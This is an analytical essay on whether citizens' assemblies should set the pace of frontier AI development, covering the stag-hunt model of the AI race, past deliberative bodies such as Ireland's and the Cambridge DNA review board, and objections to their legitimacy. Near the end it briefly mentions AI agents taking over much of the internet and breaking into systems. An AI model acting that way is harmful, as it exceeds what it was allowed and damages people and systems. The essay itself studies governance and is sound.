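In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose that an assembly set the pace of frontier AI. They begin by noting that several company leaders agreed in September on the need to slow down, but the race went on. They see two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. In their view, American companies and officials use the race with China to excuse the race between companies, arguing, "If we slow down, China wins".

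Landemore and Tang think each side would slow down if it could be sure that the others were doing so. That requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the verifying, because they would see inside the systems. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds that the evaluators apply. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set such thresholds, with no common benchmark. A Chinese official has little reason to be reassured when evaluators engaged by Anthropic report that the company has met its own standard.

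The two authors propose an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the companies and national governments. To set the pace of AI development, its members would have to decide on specific rules, such as how long a developer must wait between training a model and using it, and which test results should shorten or extend the wait. Evaluators could tell them what testing usually reveals in 30, 90 or 180 days, and later report whether the companies had waited.

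Recruiting such a body is feasible. In 2021 the organisers of a global assembly on climate change drew places at random from a map, weighted by population, and recruited 100 members near them. Creating an assembly that both the American and Chinese governments trust is harder. If its 100 members were allocated in proportion to population, about 17 would be Chinese and 4 American, while the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to figures in The Korea Times. The American government might not regard that assembly as neutral, especially if it suspected that the Chinese members were afraid to contradict their own government. Equal numbers from the two countries might satisfy both governments, but people elsewhere would then have less say than their share of the world's population warrants.

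### The stag hunt

Axios called the race between companies a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do. Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a "stag hunt", after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them for days, if they all stay at their posts. If one runs after a hare, he gets a small but certain meal, and the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and chases a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

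Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one side.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Side paces | 4 | 0 |
| Side races | 3 | 3 |

Let p be the probability that the rival will pace. Pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3, so a government should pace only if 4p > 3, or p > 75%. If two governments each think the other is 70% likely to pace, both will race, although both would prefer to pace together. If they were both pacing, neither would want to switch to racing.

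Evaluators could help by raising p. They could also reduce the loss from pacing alone, because a side that learns within weeks that its rival is racing can start racing again before it has lost much. If that lifts the score for pacing alone from 0 to 2, the side should pace whenever 4p + 2(1 − p) > 3, and the threshold falls to 50%. Quick reports are therefore valuable even if somewhat less reliable.

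Agreement is harder with more participants, because a single defector makes it fail. If five rivals are each 90% likely to pace, independently of one another, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Each would have to be about 94% likely to pace for that chance to reach 75%.

The whole argument depends on the 3 in the lower left of the table. Call that score T, the value of racing while the rival paces. Racing is then worth Tp + 3(1 − p), and a side should pace only if

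p > 3 / (7 − T)

At T = 3 the threshold is again 75%. It rises to 86% at T = 3.5 and 100% at T = 4. If T is above 4, no probability is high enough, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A side would then race even if it were certain its rival was pacing, and only a penalty for racing could sustain a slowdown.

Amodei and Altman have said things that fit a T below 4, but the US and Chinese governments mostly have not. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, that the White House adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own, and that China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". A leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated will value a lead more than a shared slowdown. Watching the rival more closely will not change his mind, but evidence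 about the danger might. So the claim that nobody prefers the hare is partly a prediction about what governments would want if they believed the more worried experts, and those experts have not persuaded even the sceptics who spent eight weeks debating them.

### What lay people have done with hard questions

Two citizens' juries on AI suggest that ordinary people can handle such a question. In 2019 researchers in England convened juries of 18 people each, in Coventry and Manchester, for five days. As van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, the jurors had to choose between more accurate AI systems and systems that could better explain their decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they favoured accuracy. For screening job applicants and dealing with minor offenders, they thought explanations at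 least as important, partly because an applicant who learns why she was turned down can do better next time. The jurors weighed accuracy and explanation differently in different situations and could say why, which is a modest example of the judgement Aristotle had in mind.

Larger exercises have used deliberative polling, in which a representative sample answers a questionnaire, discusses the subject in small groups with briefing papers and experts to question, and then answers the questionnaire again. Meta ran one with Stanford University in 2022 on harassment in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Meta followed this with two on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants. In the first of these two, most participants were willing to let chatbots draw on past conversations as long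 as users knew about it. Meta chose the subject, though, and how chatbots should behave is a far easier question than how fast to build them.

The best evidence that deliberation changes minds comes from subjects other than AI. In 2019 about 500 American voters spent a long weekend in Texas discussing national policy. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, found that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%. A comparison group that stayed at home changed much less. The participants were also better informed, but these results don't show that their new opinions were better. The concerned and sceptical forecasters who debated extinction in 2023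 barely changed their views, perhaps because they had thought about the subject for years, whereas most voters have never had to defend their views on immigration to a stranger.

Ireland is the strongest example of an assembly helping a country through a conflict of values. In 2016 and 2017 a judge and 99 randomly chosen citizens considered the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades. After five weekends, 64% of the members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters removed the ban. The assembly had found a position that most of the country could accept after thinking about it, and the referendum gave that position an authority that 99 people could not. The Irish members disagreed mainly about values and knew roughly what each option would do, but members of an assembly on the pace of AI would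 hear estimates of the risk of disaster that differ more than a hundredfold.

Supporters sometimes claim more than their evidence shows. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate brought together 150 people for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. The blog post *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* says that governments have turned over 60% of these into policy, but in 2021 the members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) credits Taiwan's online consultations and other reforms with raising trust in government from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, but in those years Taiwan also changed its government and came through the start of the pandemic unusually well.

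### The Cambridge board

In the 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Some feared they might create a dangerous microbe by accident, and in 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments. The following February, scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They agreed, in the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), that most of the work could continue, with stricter physical and biological containment for more hazardous experiments, and that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous ones. Sixteen journalists and four lawyers attended, but the scientists were setting limits on their own work, much as AI companies do now. They discussed only safety, leaving out harder questions such as military use.

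A year later Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for some of this research. By then the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, had sorted experiments into four levels of containment, from P1 to P4. After two heated public hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* recounts. The council also asked for a review board.

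The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the panel's members. People had suggested a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He chose nine residents, none of them a research scientist, and gave them two months (The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit*). They included a public health nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor.

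The board took about five months. It concluded that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra conditions, and the council made the board's proposals law in February 1977, according to Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The conditions included safety training for workers and a requirement that the committees overseeing the research include representatives of laboratory technicians. These rules went further than the federal ones, as the National Library of Medicine notes. The board's members decided which precautions their city should insist on. They did not out-think the biologists, since they took most of the conditions from other groups' reports.

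Matthew Meselson and George Wald, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the result. The Harvard Crimson quotes Wald, who had opposed the research, as saying that the board "exercised sober judgement". A process has a good claim to legitimacy when people who wanted a different outcome still respect it.

Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recommends the case as a model for AI and credits Cambridge's clear rules with making the city a centre of biotechnology. Companies may well have liked the clear rules, but they also had Harvard and MIT nearby. The case is more useful as evidence of the members' competence than as a model for institutions. Sullivan picked the members himself, so they were not a citizens' assembly in the strict sense, and they advised a council that already had the legal power to regulate laboratories in its city. They could also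 rely on a scale of containment that most biologists accepted. AI developers have no such common scale, and no city or country can keep out the effects of a model that somebody else releases.

### Who estimates and who chooses

Rose describes the usual division of work, in which the public defines values and priorities and experts put them into practice. This division has the same weakness as Sætra's AI technocracy, because conflicts of value keep arising during the practical work. For example, a tester who decides how to count a model's incomplete answer is choosing which error to risk, and no assembly will have told her which to choose.

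An assembly could narrow this problem by giving more precise instructions. If its members decided that a missed danger was 99 times as bad as a false alarm, evaluators would restrict any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, and would have to explain how they had treated borderline results. Members could choose the ratio without learning to read test logs, but they would need to see its practical effects, such as how many useful models a ratio of 99 would have delayed over the past year compared with a ratio of 9.

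In *The Honest Broker*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2007) distinguished four roles that scientists can play. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves their use to others, and a science arbiter answers officials' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for one course of action. An honest broker widens the choice by setting out the available options, including ones she dislikes. Pielke thought the first two roles suit disputes in which people share aims and the facts are fairly clear, such as whether a tornado is coming. He feared that where values conflict and the facts are uncertain, experts who claim only to report the science will slip into advocacy without admitting it.

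An honest broker advising the assembly on the pace of AI would present the options of a short wait, a long wait, a licensing system and no restriction, and describe the likely effects of each. One person can hardly do this fairly, because her own opinions will influence which options seem worth mentioning. Pielke expected that it would usually take a committee of people who disagree.

Pamuk doubts that a committee's agreed summary is what citizens need. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), she revives the "science court" that the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967, where scientists would argue both sides of a technical dispute before scientific judges. Kantrowitz wanted the judges to rule only on the facts and leave the values to politicians. Pamuk thinks facts and values are too entangled for that, so in her version experts with rival views question one another before a jury of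 citizens, who decide what to do.

When experts argue opposing sides before a jury of citizens, each side's assumptions come out because a well-informed opponent attacks them. A juror who hears one witness put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20% learns how far apart they are, which an average would hide. She can't tell who is right, but she can ask which policies would make sense on either estimate. However, a court with two sides can make them look equally well supported when they are not, and can reward whoever argues better. The organisers could partly correct for this by telling jurors how many specialists hold each view.

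*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a standing body with a narrower task. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government agency, would test how models trained on each constitution behave. Developers who refused all three could not win federal contracts that required one.

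Choosing from tested options suits lay people, and the link to contracts gives their choice some effect. Frazier's council would also have to weigh a whole set of principles, which participants in Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution never did because they voted on principles one at a time. But the council would have no control over when companies build models, only over how the models behave.

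### Scientific consensus and public support

The United Nations has divided the scientific and political work between two bodies, much as Weber separated science from politics. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to write reports that inform policy without prescribing it. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss what to do. Neither body can make binding decisions. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, which makes Washington less likely to accept the panel's account of the facts.

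Ordinary citizens have no formal place in this structure. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to it. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes one possible format, in which partners in many countries run local discussions on a common plan and combine the findings in a global report. This would cost less than flying people to Geneva, and members could talk in their own languages to people they know. But participants in different countries, such as a Kenyan and an American, would not have to answer each other's objections.

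The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for both kinds of approval. Its signatories, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Experts and the public could therefore each block development, but neither could authorise it alone. If scientists agreed that a system was safe and the public still refused, the ban would remain, which is what someone who accepts the authority claim would want.

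Both conditions need more detail than the Statement gives. Scientists could agree that a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe but disagree about whether that is safe, so a consensus on safety would depend on values as well as evidence. "Public buy-in" might mean an opinion poll, a referendum or an assembly, in one country or in all of them. The choice hardly matters for now, given the finding Wiblin cites in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The rule also starts from a ban, which places the burden of proof on those who want to build. People who expect superintelligence to cure them could fairly ask why ending the ban requires public support when imposing it did not.

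### Who frames the question

Other people choose the question an assembly answers and the evidence it uses. Members who have to choose between a 60-day wait and a 90-day wait cannot recommend a permanent ban. Frazier would have experts in government and industry compile his council's training materials, so AI companies would help educate the people who choose their models' principles.

Connections between organisers and companies can arise innocently. Gardels mentions in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* that Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's new chief global affairs officer, was a key figure in designing Engaged California, a state platform where residents are now discussing AI's effects on work and society. A critic of Anthropic could reasonably ask who wrote the briefing papers, though the connection is not evidence that the platform is biased.

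Elected legislatures face the same difficulty, since a committee chair chooses which witnesses to call. But assembly members depend more on their organisers, because legislators have staff, hear from lobbyists on several sides and can return to a subject the next year. Organisers can reduce this dependence by letting members call their own witnesses, reject the question and write their own options, and by having people on opposing sides jointly approve the briefing papers. They could also run two assemblies at once with different briefing teams. If both reached the same conclusion, the briefing probably did not determine it.

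### Members answer to no voters

The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) raises a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts*. Supporters say both that an assembly mirrors the population and that deliberation improves its members' opinions. Lafont replies that members who have changed their minds no longer mirror a population that has not. If their decision binds everyone, other citizens have to defer to people whose discussions they took no part in and whom they cannot vote out. A citizen who disagrees with the decision gets no better answer to Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", than if a panel of engineers had made it.

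In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore defends lotteries by arguing that they give every citizen the same chance to govern, while elections favour the rich, the confident and the well connected. This is a real form of equality that the engineers cannot claim. In a global assembly of 100, however, each person's chance of a seat would be about one in 80 million, and people who are not selected may still ask why they should obey those who are.

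Chance can also change the result in a small assembly. If 52% of a population favours a slowdown, a random group of 101 people will have a majority against it about a third of the time. If 60% favour it, this happens only about 2% of the time. Organisers can balance the members by age, sex and region, but not by opinions they haven't asked about, so a narrow vote is weak evidence of what the public would decide.

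Lafont would keep assemblies to challenge official policy, warn the public about neglected problems and start wider debates, but would leave binding decisions to bodies that all citizens can influence. The Irish procedure fits this well, because the members made a recommendation and every voter then had an equal say. Landemore also favours combining assemblies with referendums where possible. But the world has no electorate that could vote on the pace of AI, so a global assembly would have to persuade governments. Landemore compares the kind of global constitution she hopes for to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which makes violations embarrassing. Embarrassment lowers the score for racing a little, which might be enough where T is only just above 4.

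The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on AI and democracy for concentrating on random selection and deliberation, and recommends studying enduring publics instead. Parties, unions and churches continue to exist after a citizens' assembly would have submitted its report and disbanded. The members of the French assembly could only assess what the government had done, whereas a union whose members feel cheated can strike or campaign against a minister.

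### Slow assemblies and fast technology

Nine residents of Cambridge took five months to decide about one kind of laboratory. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he was right, a global assembly might not have reported in time, even if work to organise it had begun that month.

Landemore would start with the fastest method available, so that there is at least a first version if time runs out. Chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do, and AI systems would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions, and national and global assemblies could later amend or replace it.

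She concedes that this version would have limited legitimacy, because the companies would be running a consultation about themselves and people who don't use chatbots would have no voice. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that AI models often express more extreme values than the average respondent in a survey of 88 countries. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. The comparison is less reassuring for decisions about pace, because a launch could go too badly for anyone to correct.

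A better answer is to keep assemblies away from emergencies. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that they are well suited to saying how much risk a society is prepared to bear, which does not normally require them to diagnose an urgent incident. They can then work slowly. Members could settle the ratio of 99 in the spring, and officials could apply it overnight in an emergency that autumn. As with Caputo's standing instructions, officials would have no guidance from the assembly in an emergency of a kind that no member had imagined.

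Deciding in advance also carries a risk, because governments may keep relying on a judgement after it is out of date. *World citizen assembly about AI* gives the example of an imaginary climate assembly in the early 1970s. It would probably have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change a long-term problem, and governments might have kept citing that verdict for decades. An assembly that met in 2023, before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems, could also have dismissed the possibility that they would. Frazier's council would have to reconsider its choices every two years, and the agency that tests the models could reconvene it sooner if the models' capabilities changed.
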